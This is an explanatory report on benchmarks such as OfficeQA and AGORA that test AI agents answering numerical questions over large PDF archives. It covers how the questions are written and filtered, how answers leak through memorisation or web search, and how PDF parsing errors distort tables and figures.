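# Evaluating AI agents on numerical questions over large PDF collections

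## What the tests ask an agent to do

In numerical question answering over document archives, an AI system receives a question and a large collection of documents, usually PDF files, and must return one answer that a program can check. The figures it needs are on a few pages among thousands. It has to find those pages, read the right cells from their tables, make sure the numbers measure the same thing, and then calculate. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with reference answers. Since late 2025, they have published several that use whole archives.

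OfficeQA is the best documented of these tests. Databricks, an American data and AI software company, released it in late 2025 with one archive of US Treasury records and later added a second. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, the company built the test because its customers need exact figures from their large collections of scans, reports and tables, and even an invoice number that is off by one can do serious damage. Those collections are private, but the Treasury's publications are free for anyone to use and present many of the same difficulties. The Databricks researchers call the skill being tested "grounded reasoning", meaning that the answer has to be based on the documents.

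### One question from start to finish

The first OfficeQA archive is the Treasury Bulletin, a periodical that reports where the federal government's money came from and where it went. The Treasury published it monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that, at 100 to 200 pages an issue, or about 89,000 pages in all. In a sample question from *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), the agent must add up the individual calendar months to get total US expenditure on "national defense and associated activities" for 1953 and for 1940, then find the absolute difference between the two totals after adjusting for inflation. The agent must use the annual average of the consumer price index for urban consumers, without seasonal adjustment, as reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

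A solver who starts with the archive and a web browser has to do roughly the following.

1. Find the bulletins. The figures come from two separate issues, and the year on the cover is a poor guide to the year in the tables. For a simpler OfficeQA question, which concerns only the 1940 total, EvalScope's *OfficeQA*, a page in the manual of a testing toolkit, lists the January 1941 issue as the source.
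2. Read the tables. Each issue contains many, so the solver must locate the one on budget expenditures and, within it, the entries for national defense.
3. Select the months. The 1940 table also gives totals for earlier years, and Databricks points out the trap: those totals cover fiscal years. The federal fiscal year then ran from July to June, so half of fiscal 1940 lies in calendar 1939.
4. Add up twelve monthly values for each year. For 1940 the reference answer to the simpler question is 2,602 million dollars.
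5. Look up the price index on the web.
6. Convert the 1940 total into 1953 dollars.
7. Subtract one total from the other, drop any minus sign, and round to two decimal places.

With S for the sum of a year's monthly values and P for that year's average price index, the last two steps come to

D = |S₁₉₅₃ − S₁₉₄₀ × (P₁₉₅₃ / P₁₉₄₀)|

This is the natural reading of the question, but the wording is somewhat ambiguous because it refers to correcting both sums with the 1953 index, and the 1953 sum is already in 1953 dollars. The question also includes no unit, so the solver has to take "millions of dollars" from the tables.

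The arithmetic is simple. Databricks wanted questions that are difficult because they take precision and patience, but that a person without special training could still answer. The calculation draws on 24 table cells and two index values, and a wrong digit in any of them carries through to the final answer. Under exact match, the strictest form of marking, a numerical answer must exactly equal the reference answer, so an agent that gets only six of the seven steps right receives no credit.

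Another sample question needs only one bulletin but requires a statistical fit. The solver fits a straight line by least squares to federal income tax receipts for 1929 to 1942 and returns the slope and intercept. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report that, in the set both samples come from, 62% of questions need analysis beyond basic arithmetic, 22% need an outside value from the internet, such as a historical exchange rate, and 11% draw on three or more bulletins. About 3% depend on a chart, including one that asks how many local peaks there are in the line plots on a particular page of the September 1990 issue.

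Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* reports that questions on the newer archive draw on an average of 6.7 source documents and a maximum of 24, compared with about two per question in the earlier set. One question of medium difficulty asks about the growth of Medicare spending between fiscal 1990 and 1994. The solver must open five annual statements, take the latest revised figure for each year, and fit a line through the five points. An easier question asks what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793, and under which payment warrants. It needs only one page, but the solver has to know that the clerk's "do." stands for "ditto".

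### What a PDF contains

The Portable Document Format, or PDF, preserves the look of a page but usually doesn't record the rows and columns that a person sees in the 1940 table. When a word processor or publishing program produces the file, each page is in effect a list of instructions for placing characters and drawing lines at given positions, and a table is a group of characters that line up. The format has optional tags for marking headings and tables, but a program cannot count on finding them. Without them, it has to work out from the positions which number belongs under which heading.

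*pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in half of its benchmark by using PDFs that also have a structured version, such as a web page or a LaTeX file. The questions come from the structured version, which preserves the tables, while the system under test can start from the PDF.

Unlike a digitally produced file, a scan is only a picture of a page, and its digits are stored as patterns of dark and light dots. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns such an image into characters. Scanning software often stores the result inside the PDF as a text layer, which is invisible, machine-readable text behind the image that lets people search or copy from some scanned documents. The text layer may be missing, and in old scans it is often wrong. The Treasury Bulletins are scans up to 1996 and digital files from then on. Many had a text layer, but Databricks removed it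 from the test files because its accuracy was low, so every system has to read the pages itself.

Parsing means turning PDF pages into text and tables that a program can search and read. A human reader may be able to correct a slightly scrambled conversion by eye, but an agent adding up a column cannot. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes correct table structure among the things a parser must preserve if agents are to act on its output. Some tests supply pre-parsed documents, which have already been converted to text, so that the agent doesn't have to do this work. OfficeQA comes in both raw and pre-parsed forms so that researchers can see how much the conversion helps.

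### Agent, harness and corpus

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as file search, a code interpreter or web search until it gives an answer. On the defense question, the model might first request a search for "national defense" in the issues from 1941. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model might then use tools to read one file more closely, add the monthly figures with a few lines of code, and search the web for the price index.

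The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and sets the rules for using them. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. A benchmark score therefore measures both, and the same model can score differently in another harness. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran each company's model in that company's own agent software, with file search, command-line tools, code and web access. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs every model in one minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its agents have no internet connection and must answer within 200 turns of the loop and one hour.

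The corpus is the fixed collection of documents that the agent may search. Fixing it keeps the test repeatable, since web pages can change or disappear, and lets question writers tie each answer to the documents. A model can sometimes give an old Treasury figure without searching, using information retained from training (parametric knowledge), so benchmark builders try to remove questions that a model can answer this way.

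Researchers can also remove the search step by giving the system the oracle pages, the exact pages a question needs, so that it only has to read and calculate. If a system fails on the whole archive but succeeds with the oracle pages, the problem was probably finding them.

### Why the agent has to search

AGORA's document collections are too large for current models to take in at once. The limit on how much a model can take in is its context window, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. AGORA's documents total 372 million tokens, divided into eight collections. An agent gets only one collection for each question, but even the smallest, on business, holds 22 million tokens, enough to fill a window of one million tokens 22 times. The largest, on finance, holds 117 million.

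The Treasury Bulletins are of similar size. According to EvalScope, the parsed text is about 460 megabytes in some 900 files. That is about 115 million tokens at four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English prose, though tables full of digits may well need more. An agent could in principle read the archive in pieces. But without some way of reusing the work, answering 133 questions once each would mean processing around 15 billion tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant.

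A larger context window would not solve the problem either. Schimanski and colleagues gave several openly available models the full parsed text of a single document, so no search was needed. Answers tended to be worse when the document was long, when the relevant passages were far apart, and when they were in the middle of the document. The larger models were less affected, and none of the models tested was a leading model of late 2026, so the effect may be smaller today. Even so, a model with an entire archive in its context window would still have to pick out two tables from 89,000 pages, many of which contain similar tables for other years.

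Databricks' human solvers also spent most of their time locating the figures. They took 50 minutes per question on average.

### From supplied passages to whole archives

Earlier datasets of financial questions did not test search. FinQA and TAT-QA, from the early 2020s, test calculation with figures from company reports, and TAT-QA mixes tables with the text around them. FinanceBench, from 2023, asks questions about American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) observe in *GDP.pdf* that in nearly all work of this kind, the model receives cleaned input, either extracted text or a single table or chart. That was a sensible way to study calculation, but it left out most of what makes the defense question difficult.

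Schimanski and colleagues gathered nine older collections, including these three, and tried to use their questions on whole documents. Quality filters discarded 58% of the questions, mainly because so many referred to one particular passage or table. A question such as "What is the value in this table?" makes sense only to someone who already has the table.

GAIA and BrowseComp, two well-known tests of agents that search, use the open web, where the evidence can change from one month to the next. GDPval, a test of professional tasks, instead supplies the documents with each task, fewer than two on average, and relies on human experts for marking. OfficeQA combines a closed archive with calculation and automatic marking. Guo and colleagues name its Pro version as the closest predecessor of their own test, AGORA, but object that all its documents come from one source, so an agent might do well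 by learning the habits of a single publisher. AGORA therefore covers eight fields, from agriculture to law. However, it does not test whether agents can handle PDF pages, because its builders converted all the files, spreadsheets as well as PDFs, to plain text in advance.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark that tests finding information more than calculating with it. Its 800 PDFs range from restaurant menus to financial filings of several hundred pages. The words or figures of each answer must appear in the documents, and about 83% of the questions need evidence from only one place. Some questions still require arithmetic. One sample question asks for Minnesota's surplus revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. No single report covers all six years, so the agent has to find two reports and add up the values.

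pdfQA and GDP.pdf stay closer to the older design. Each of their questions belongs to one known PDF, and no archive stands behind it. They differ from FinQA and its contemporaries in starting from the original file, with its footnotes, merged cells and scanning faults. In GDP.pdf the model also works without tools, so the test is of a model reading a document and not of an agent in the sense above. Both are useful here for comparison, because they show how hard the reading remains once the right document is already on the desk.

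The table below compares the main benchmarks. OfficeQA Full is the complete first set of questions, and OfficeQA Pro is the harder subset that at least one of two strong agents got wrong during construction.

| Benchmark | Corpus | Questions | Answer type | Must the system search an archive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Full | US Treasury Bulletins from 1939 to 2025, about 89,000 pages | 246 | One checkable answer, usually numerical | Yes, and the web for some questions |
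| OfficeQA Pro | Same as OfficeQA Full | 133 | One checkable answer, numerical in 99% of cases | Yes, and the web for 22% of questions |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | US Treasury accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024, about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages | 90 | One checkable answer, sometimes in several parts | Yes, and the web for 10% of questions |
| AGORA | Eight collections with 9,664 documents in all, converted to text, 372 million tokens | 362 | One number | Yes, within one collection and without the web |
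| MADQA | 800 PDFs, 18,619 pages | 2,250 | Words or figures from the documents, with the supporting pages | Yes, without outside knowledge |
| pdfQA | One known PDF per question, including financial reports, research articles and books | 1,982 synthetic and 2,041 human-annotated | Yes or no, a value, a single word, or open-ended text in the synthetic part; mixed in the rest | No |
| GDP.pdf | One attached PDF per question, from ten professional fields | 100 | Free text, marked against a list of criteria | No |

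## How the questions are written, checked and filtered

People wrote the questions in OfficeQA Full and Pro. Databricks used AI agents for most of that work in Pro V2, as did Guo and colleagues for AGORA. Each team also removed questions that models could answer too easily, and the choice of which questions to remove has a large effect on the scores.

### People write, agents help to check

The Databricks researchers wrote the first questions and answers. Annotators from two companies, SuperAnnotate and Turing, then wrote more in the same style. According to SuperAnnotate, its annotators first searched the bulletins for parts that are hard to interpret, such as complex tables, tricky footnotes and data spread over several pages, and based their questions on those.

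According to *OfficeQA Pro*, annotators had to avoid trivia, such as who first tracked national defense spending, and make clear whether a year is fiscal or calendar and whether dollars are nominal or adjusted for inflation. This second requirement probably explains the clumsy phrase "all individual calendar months" in the defense question. USAFacts, a not-for-profit organization that analyzes government data, reviewed the questions to see whether a working analyst might ask them.

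The checking went as follows.

1. A second annotator answered each question from the PDF pages that its writer had used.
2. If the two answers differed, a third annotator reviewed the question.
3. AI agents attempted the questions, and human reviewers looked into the conflicting answers. If an agent had simply failed, nothing changed. If its answer was equally good under the wording, the reviewers rewrote the question. If the agent was right and the reference answer wrong, they corrected the reference answer.
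4. The reviewers repeated step 3 in a second round.

Agents can catch problems that the human check misses. A second annotator given the right pages can confirm the reading and the arithmetic, but will not notice that a later bulletin prints a revised figure or that another table has a series with almost the same name. An agent searching the archive may find these alternatives. The human check is also noisy. When three of the annotators later took 30 questions as a test, with the right pages supplied, they matched the reference answer only 51% of the time on average.

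However, if an agent and the question's writer misread a table in the same way, their answers will agree and there will be no discrepancy to investigate. Some faults were missed, and Databricks has revised a number of questions since the first release, partly on suggestions from GitHub users.

### Agents write, people review

Databricks found this process slow, costly and hard to scale, so for Pro V2 it used synthetic data, which is generated by software. Databricks says the software starts each question by randomly drawing a time period, a method of analysis and a target number of source documents, along with a topic from a list that the company developed with USAFacts. A synthesis agent then searches the archive for evidence that fits these choices and writes a question, an answer and a chain of reasoning that leads back to the documents.

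Independent solver agents attempt each question from scratch, and a verification agent reviews their solutions. Only questions with verifiably correct answers go on to human reviewers, who examine the question, answer, reasoning and cited evidence alongside solutions from additional models. The reviewers keep a question only if both its meaning and its answer are beyond doubt.

The random draw produced one of the hardest questions, which asks for a forecast of the combined net outlays of five federal bodies, among them NASA and the State Department, in fiscal 1989. The solver needs eight annual statements, for fiscal 1981 to 1988, and must apply the Theta method, which averages two forecasts. One extends a straight line through the series, and the other smooths a version of the series in which every deviation from that line is doubled. Random draws keep the questions from clustering around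 the topics and methods that human writers favor. They can also produce combinations that few analysts would ask for, although one automatic check is for analytical relevance.

The number of source documents is an input, so Databricks could aim for questions that draw on many documents. The median is 5.5 documents per question, and 74% of the questions need four or more. Charts matter in 7% of V2 questions, compared with 3% in Pro.

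The procedure may also drop sound questions that are too hard for every solver agent, because their answers are harder to verify. Databricks does not name the models behind these agents, so outsiders cannot tell which models on its leaderboard were used to build the test.

### Hiding the search terms

Guo and colleagues built AGORA with an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their software cuts the documents into chunks, such as five pages of a PDF, and ranks them with a simple formula that gives points for numbers, tables and spreadsheets covering many years. The top 100 chunks in each field serve as starting points.

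In the drafting stage, the agent takes one of these chunks and searches the collection for facts that link it to other files. It then writes a question, a reasoning path and code that verifies the answer. In the refinement stage, the agent tries to answer the drafted question, checks that the question, reasoning and answer agree, and rewrites any question that fails.

The obfuscation stage deals with questions that give away too much. Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage:

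- **Lexical leakage** means that words in the question lead to the evidence within one or two searches. A question about "national defense and associated activities" leaks in this way if the right table has that heading.
- **Structural leakage** means that the question states something the solver should have to work out, such as the name of a company that only one of the documents identifies.

The agent runs a set of attack tests for both kinds, replaces the exposed words and names with descriptions, and tests again.

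The resulting questions can be cryptic. A finance question in AGORA mentions "a primary-production stock basket" and, within it, "an upstream animal-protein group", which presumably mean agricultural shares and livestock breeders. Obscuring the terms makes sense because people often don't know which words a document uses, and an agent given the exact heading has less searching to do. But someone in an office would normally name the industry, so part of AGORA's difficulty comes from deciphering the question. This is much less of a problem in OfficeQA.

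After filtering, Codex reviews each question with two subagents, one given only the question and the other also given the reasoning path. People then check the questions that pass. Annotators later reworked 40 of the final answers and confirmed them all. Because they could see the reference reasoning, this audit was better suited to catching calculation errors than to finding other valid readings. The builders checked the answers against the converted text, not the original PDFs. If the conversion garbled a digit, the same wrong digit may be in both the agent's files and the reference answer.

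### Answers that models remember

Benchmark builders remove questions that a model can answer from what it learned in training. They ask the model each question without supplying any documents and discard those it gets right. Databricks did this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025 from Anthropic and OpenAI, and 246 questions remained.

Most of the discarded questions were simple or general, according to Databricks. One asked which federal trust fund had the largest increase in investment in the fiscal year when George H. W. Bush became president. But a model also solved a question that seems to need the archive. It asks for a two-sample t-test of whether the mean interest rate on Treasury bonds changed between 1942–1945 and 1946–1949, and wants the t-statistic to two decimal places. With x̄ for the mean rate in each period, s² for its variance and n for the number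 of observations, the statistic is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The calculation compares the gap between the two means with how much the rates vary within each period. With one rate per year, the solver needs eight values, and a small error in any of them could change the second decimal place of the answer. Databricks reports that the model used financial records it had memorized in training and then calculated the answer correctly.

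The filter covers only the models that Databricks ran it on. By March 2026, *OfficeQA Pro* had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some questions from memory that earlier models could not. With no documents or tools, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered 2.3% of the Pro questions (three questions) correctly at exact match, and GPT-5.4 answered 0.8% (one question). These models are now several releases old, so the check would have to be repeated for current ones.

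When answers within 5% of the reference also count as correct, the same models score between 17% and 24%. They could evidently recall the rough size of many figures. On a question about a federal debt ratio, models used figures from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, and applied the wrong definition of debt, but came within about 0.5% of the answer. Requiring an exact match excludes most of this kind of recall, which a lenient marking rule would credit.

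AGORA's filter is narrower because it uses a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it could miss facts that only GPT-5.5 or Gemini had memorized. Guo and colleagues expect the filter to become less reliable as training data includes more documents of this kind.

### Answers on the web

A model with a search tool can also, in principle, find the Treasury Bulletins without the supplied archive, because they are online in FRASER, a digital library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. With web search but no supplied documents, GPT-5.4 answered 11.3% of the Pro questions, and Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 3.0% each.

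These scores are a poor guide to how much the web can help, because each model had to search, reason and answer in a single response of limited length, without an agent loop. Opus 4.6 reached the limit before answering in about 80% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4. An agent with more time could well do better.

Agents with web access could also have looked up the answers directly, because Databricks originally kept the questions, answers and links to the source documents in a public GitHub repository. *OfficeQA Pro* acknowledges the risk but reports that none of the models in the web-search test referred to these files. When Databricks tested human solvers, it withheld the benchmark's name so that they could not look up the answers. In May 2026 the company moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. According to the README of the OfficeQA repository, users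 now have to request access to the questions and answers, which is meant to keep agents from finding them on the web.

Leaks of this kind can affect scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that come across test material while searching. They distinguish three levels of severity:

- the search turns up pages about the benchmark;
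- the agent finds the question or its source passage, but not the answer;
- the agent finds the question together with its answer.

The main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of mostly medical questions. In one older set, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When it found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Leakage raised overall scores by up to 4%.

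Medical exam questions are copied across many websites, whereas OfficeQA's answers were officially available in one place, for about half a year, so the effect on OfficeQA may have been much smaller. Restricting access in May 2026 could not undo earlier exposure, because people may have copied the files and the answers may have entered the training data of later models. For agents that had web access before then, the search logs are the best evidence of whether they found the answers, and Wang and colleagues recommend making such logs available.

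AGORA's agents work offline, so they cannot find answers this way. Guo and colleagues also scanned all 724 command logs from their two strongest models and found no correct run in which the agent had read a file containing the answers.

### What the difficulty filter does to the scores

Databricks ran two agents on all 246 questions, one using Claude Opus 4.5 and the other GPT-5.1. Both worked from pre-parsed documents. Databricks labeled the 113 questions that both agents answered correctly as easy, and the remaining 133 became Pro.

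Filtering out the easy questions raised the share that need a web lookup from 16% in OfficeQA Full to 22% in Pro. By subtraction, about 9% of the easy questions need one. The easy questions also tend to need fewer pages and simpler arithmetic.

The filter has a much larger effect on the scores of the two agents behind it. Databricks' first announcement implies that the Claude agent answered about 67% of the full set correctly with pre-parsed documents, and the GPT agent about 53%. That is roughly 165 and 129 questions. If those were the runs that decided the split, each agent's score on Pro follows from

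score on Pro = (correct answers on Full − 113) / 133

The Claude agent falls to 52 out of 133, or 39%, and the GPT agent to 16 out of 133, or 12%. The scores fall only because the Pro set excludes the questions that both agents could answer, so no Pro question was solved by both in those runs.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a filter of this kind cannot favor the models whose answers it uses, provided that those same answers are also used for scoring. When a panel of models votes on which questions stay, one member's vote matters only if the other votes leave the decision open. In those cases, the question stays if the member gets it wrong and is removed if the member gets it right. The member therefore cannot score higher on the remaining questions than it would if an outside model had voted in its place.

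Li found that on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this penalty was 4.1 percentage points for a model on a panel of eight, but only 0.4 points on a panel of 96. Databricks' panel had only two members, fewer than any Li tested, and its rule for keeping questions was different, so these figures don't give a direct estimate for Pro. They do suggest that the penalty is a greater concern with small panels.

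Much of the penalty goes away when a model answers again under different conditions. In Li's tests, the penalty was only about a third as large when models answered a second time with differently worded prompts. Something similar may have happened with Pro. When Databricks later reran both models, GPT-5.1 scored 45% and Opus 4.5 scored 47%. Databricks had also changed the harness and revised some questions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from answering again.

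In the same test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had no part in the filter, scored 43%. The filter cannot explain why the other two were ahead, because it worked against them. It may exaggerate the progress of newer models, though. Opus 4.6 scored 57%, ten points more than Opus 4.5, but Databricks had chosen the questions partly because Opus 4.5 got them wrong. (When the tables were in a different text format, the two models tied at 56%.)

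Newer models may also have a slight disadvantage if they are from the same family as a panel member. When half of a panel came from one family, Li found a penalty of 0.7 points for other models in that family. He recommends reporting the results of panel members and related models separately.

Filtering for difficulty can also select faulty questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 models. Human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions. These questions were harder for almost every model, and hardest for models built on the same base as the one used for filtering. The models' rankings also changed depending on which model was used as the filter.

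The same could happen in Pro, because an agent that gives the right answer still counts as wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose that seven of the 246 reference answers had errors. Nearly all of those questions would end up in Pro, so the error rate would rise from 3% in the full set to 5% in Pro. The two rounds of checking with agents should have reduced this problem, since they targeted conflicts between agents' answers and the reference answers.

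AGORA's filter removed questions that all three models on a panel (GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models) answered correctly. To see whether this had skewed the test, Guo and colleagues gave 102 of the discarded questions to two models from outside the panel, which solved 92% and 95% of them. This suggests the discarded questions were easy for strong models in general, but it does not show whether the panel models are at a disadvantage on the remaining questions. Testing that would require running the panel models on the discarded questions again and comparing their results with those of the outside models.

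The difficulty filter also limits what Pro scores show about ordinary office work. SuperAnnotate concludes from OfficeQA's results that top models "aren't business-ready", citing, among other figures, a score below 25% on the hardest questions. But people designed those questions to be hard, and Databricks then selected them because agents got them wrong. OfficeQA Full is less selective, but it also leaves out questions that models could answer from memory. USAFacts judged whether an analyst might ask these questions, but not how often they come up. An agent that scores 50% on Pro could do much better or worse on the questions that a particular company's staff ask.

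## How PDF pages become text, and what goes wrong

Parsing comes before any search or calculation, and parsing errors are hard to catch later because the agent often has only the extracted text, not the page.

### From page to text

Parsers differ in detail, but nearly all of them have to do the following.

1. Render the page, which means drawing it as an image at some resolution. A scan is already an image, though the software may straighten it or raise the contrast.
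2. Detect the layout. A model draws boxes around the parts of the page and labels each one as a heading, paragraph, table, chart or footnote.
3. Recognize the characters in each box and note their positions.
4. Rebuild the tables. The software decides which characters make up a cell, and which row and column the cell belongs to. If a table has no ruled lines, the gaps between the numbers are the main clue. The software also has to notice when one heading covers several columns.
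5. Set the reading order. A page has two dimensions and a text file only one, so the boxes have to go into a sequence. On a page with two columns of prose, reading straight across would splice together unrelated sentences.
6. Write the result to a file.

The file format limits how much of a table's structure survives. Plain text can show columns only by spacing. Markdown separates cells with vertical bars, but its tables have just one header row. HTML, the language of web pages, can make a heading span several columns or rows. JSON, a format for structured data, can also store the coordinates of every element, so a person can trace a number back to its place on the page. The parsers that Databricks compared for *OfficeQA Pro* supply these coordinates, but Databricks dropped them as clutter, joined the text of all the elements in reading order, and gave the agents one text file per bulletin.

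### Text layers, OCR engines and vision-language models

The quickest way to get the characters is to copy them from the PDF's text layer. They are exact in a digitally produced PDF but often wrong in a scan, and OfficeQA's test files have no text layer.

Classical OCR starts from the image. Tesseract, a free engine that dates back to the 1980s, finds the lines of text in an image and recognizes the characters in each line. It runs on an ordinary computer, but it does not rebuild tables. In its plain text output, a table row is a line of numbers separated by spaces, and if a cell was empty, the line may not show which one.

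Vision-language models read the page image and write out the text in a single pass, often with the tables in HTML. They use context, so they can restore a smudged word that Tesseract could not read. Context helps much less with a smudged digit, but the model will still write something plausible. These models can also add things that are not on the page. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a parser test from the software company LlamaIndex, shows a page for which the parser Mistral OCR 4.1 made up an entire table of percentages.

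Many commercial products combine these methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, vision-language models tend to be better at reading a page's content, and specialized parsers at capturing its layout and each element's position. Poor image quality hurts both. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on clean pages and degraded versions of them. On real degraded pages, parsers built as a chain of specialized steps lost an average of 14.2 points out of 100, while general vision-language models lost 9.3. This smaller loss favors the general models for an archive like the Treasury's, where everything before 1996 is a scan.

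### One table, one column out of place

*OfficeQA Pro* includes a typical Treasury table, on the currency and coin outstanding on September 30, 1990. The table has two levels of headings below the date. The first column of figures is headed "Total currency and coin". The next four share the heading "Currency" and the last three share "Coin", and each of these seven also has its own lower heading, such as "Total" or "U.S. notes".

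In HTML, the parser must mark "Total currency and coin" as two rows high, because it has no lower heading. Suppose the parser leaves out this mark. The row of lower headings then has a free place at its left end, and all seven slide one column to the left. The numbers stay where they were. For the row of amounts outstanding, rounded to millions of dollars, this is the result:

| Value | Correct heading | Heading after the shift |
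|---|---|---|
| 317,134 | Total currency and coin | Total currency and coin > Total |
| 297,502 | Currency > Total | Currency > Federal Reserve notes |
| 296,914 | Currency > Federal Reserve notes | Currency > U.S. notes |
| 323 | Currency > U.S. notes | Currency > No longer issued |
| 266 | Currency > No longer issued | Currency > Total |
| 19,632 | Coin > Total | Coin > Dollars |
| 2,025 | Coin > Dollars | Coin > Fractional coin |
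| 17,608 | Coin > Fractional coin | Coin |

Every digit is right, but seven of the eight values are under the wrong heading. An agent that looks up the total currency outstanding gets $266 million, when the true figure is $297.5 billion. It might notice that error, because the parts add up to far more than $266 million. It is less likely to notice that it got $19.6 billion for dollar coins instead of the correct $2.0 billion.

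An empty cell can cause a similar shift in a single row. If the parser skips the cell, every value to its right moves one column left, while the rest of the table remains correct. Doulcet and colleagues count both kinds of shift as critical errors, their term for errors that can mislead a reader.

### Digits, footnotes and units

A misread digit usually leaves a number that looks normal. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of OCR on financial documents, gives the example of 21,429,000 misread as 21,829,000. *OfficeQA Pro* gives the example of a table in the February 1950 bulletin that lists monthly budget expenditures for 1940 to 1943. The parsed version has errors in July 1941 and May 1942. These errors would not affect the defense question from the start of this report, which needs only 1940, but they would affect a regression over the whole period.

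Small error rates add up. The defense question draws on 24 monthly figures. If those for 1940 have three digits each and those for 1953 have four, that makes 84 digits. A parser that gets 99.9% of digits right, with errors independent of one another, will get all 84 right with probability

0.999⁸⁴ ≈ 0.92

At 99% accuracy per digit, the probability falls to 43%. In practice, errors cluster on faded or crooked pages, so the probability would be higher than this for most questions and much lower for some.

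Misreading a small mark can change a number's value. Accountants often put negative numbers in parentheses, so a parser that drops the parentheses turns a loss into a gain. A speck of dirt can be read as a decimal point. If the parser does not recognize a raised 2 after 323 as a footnote mark, the value becomes 3,232. The footnote itself, which may explain that a figure is preliminary or leaves something out, can end up far from the table or disappear.

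Merged cells cause problems when the page shows a label only once for several rows. A table may have "1940" beside January and nothing beside the other eleven months. A person can see that the year covers them all, but if the parser doesn't repeat it on each row, a search for a line with both "1940" and "March" finds nothing.

Units are easy to lose for a similar reason. A line such as "In millions of dollars" often appears above the table, and the Treasury changed its units over the years. Even when the parser keeps the line, a file search that returns only the matching row leaves it out, so the agent has to go back and read the top of the table.

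### Two centuries of typography

The archive behind OfficeQA Pro V2 starts in 1793, which creates further problems. Databricks mentions the long s (ſ), an old form of the letter that looks much like an f. If the parser mistakes it for an f and outputs "Treafury", a search for "Treasury" will miss that page. Clerks also wrote "do." (ditto) instead of repeating an entry. If the parser copies this exactly, a search for the full entry finds only the first of several rows. The agent must then read the rows below and recognize that the entry applies to them too.

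Some early volumes have wide foldout pages, packed with figures in poorly aligned rows and columns. If the software renders every page at the same width in pixels, digits on a foldout three times as wide as a normal page come out a third as wide. By the mid-nineteenth century, the accounts ran across two pages, so a parser that handles one page at a time may separate the halves of a table.

### Charts

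Some conversions drop charts entirely. Databricks left figures out of the parsed text for OfficeQA Pro, and its agents did poorly on the few questions that need figures. Giving the models the image did not solve the problem, because they could not trace lines on a dense chart precisely enough.

A parser can instead rebuild the data behind a chart as a table. In tests that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, the parsers from Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Extend each recovered less than 2% of the data points checked. By November, LlamaIndex's best parser scored 92.6 out of 100 on the charts in ParseBench-2, but the lowest score was still only 1.2. By default, several products describe a chart in words rather than extract its values.

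### Agents that do their own parsing

An agent given raw PDFs has to choose and run the parsing software itself. In Databricks' pilot runs for *OfficeQA Pro*, the agents spent most of their time and tool calls installing PDF-reading libraries, and took two to four hours per question. The researchers then installed a large set of tools in advance, including tesseract and five other OCR engines. This cut the average time per question to between 13 and 31 minutes, depending on the agent, and reduced the cost by half to two-thirds.

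The agents used the tools differently. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, turned pages into images and ran tesseract on them one after another. About 90% of its tool calls used such OCR and PDF programs. This brute-force approach was quick because a single command could process many pages on the local machine without calling the model for each one. GPT-5.4 took 13 minutes per question, compared with 31 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also gained the most from pre-parsed documents (20 points, compared with six for Claude), which is consistent with tesseract's weakness on tables.

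Claude made 65% of its roughly 11,000 tool calls with Read, the file reader built into Anthropic's agent software. Read can pass images and PDF pages to the model as well as text, so Claude may have looked at the page itself in some of these calls, even though *OfficeQA Pro* reports that all agents parsed PDFs with tools or libraries rather than with their models' own abilities.

Newer models can still get stuck at this stage. On OfficeQA Pro V2, Databricks found that Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's own software, tended to try repeatedly to parse many documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per question. The same model cost about a ninth as much in Databricks' Genie agent, which works from pre-parsed documents. But Genie also differs in other ways, and its figure excludes the one-time cost of parsing the archive.

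### Three parsers with the same agent

To isolate the effect of the parser, Databricks ran the same agent on text files from three parsers: Docling, an open-source library; unstructured.io, a commercial service; and ai_parse_document, Databricks' own product. The agent could search and read files, run Python code and search the web, with a limit of 200 steps per question. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each answered the 133 Pro questions using each parser's output.

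| Parser | Average accuracy | Average agent cost per question | Price of parsing the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai_parse_document | 50.4% | $5.29 | $178 |
| Docling | 38.4% | $8.18 | No license fee |
| unstructured.io | 31.1% | More than $8.18 | $2,670 |

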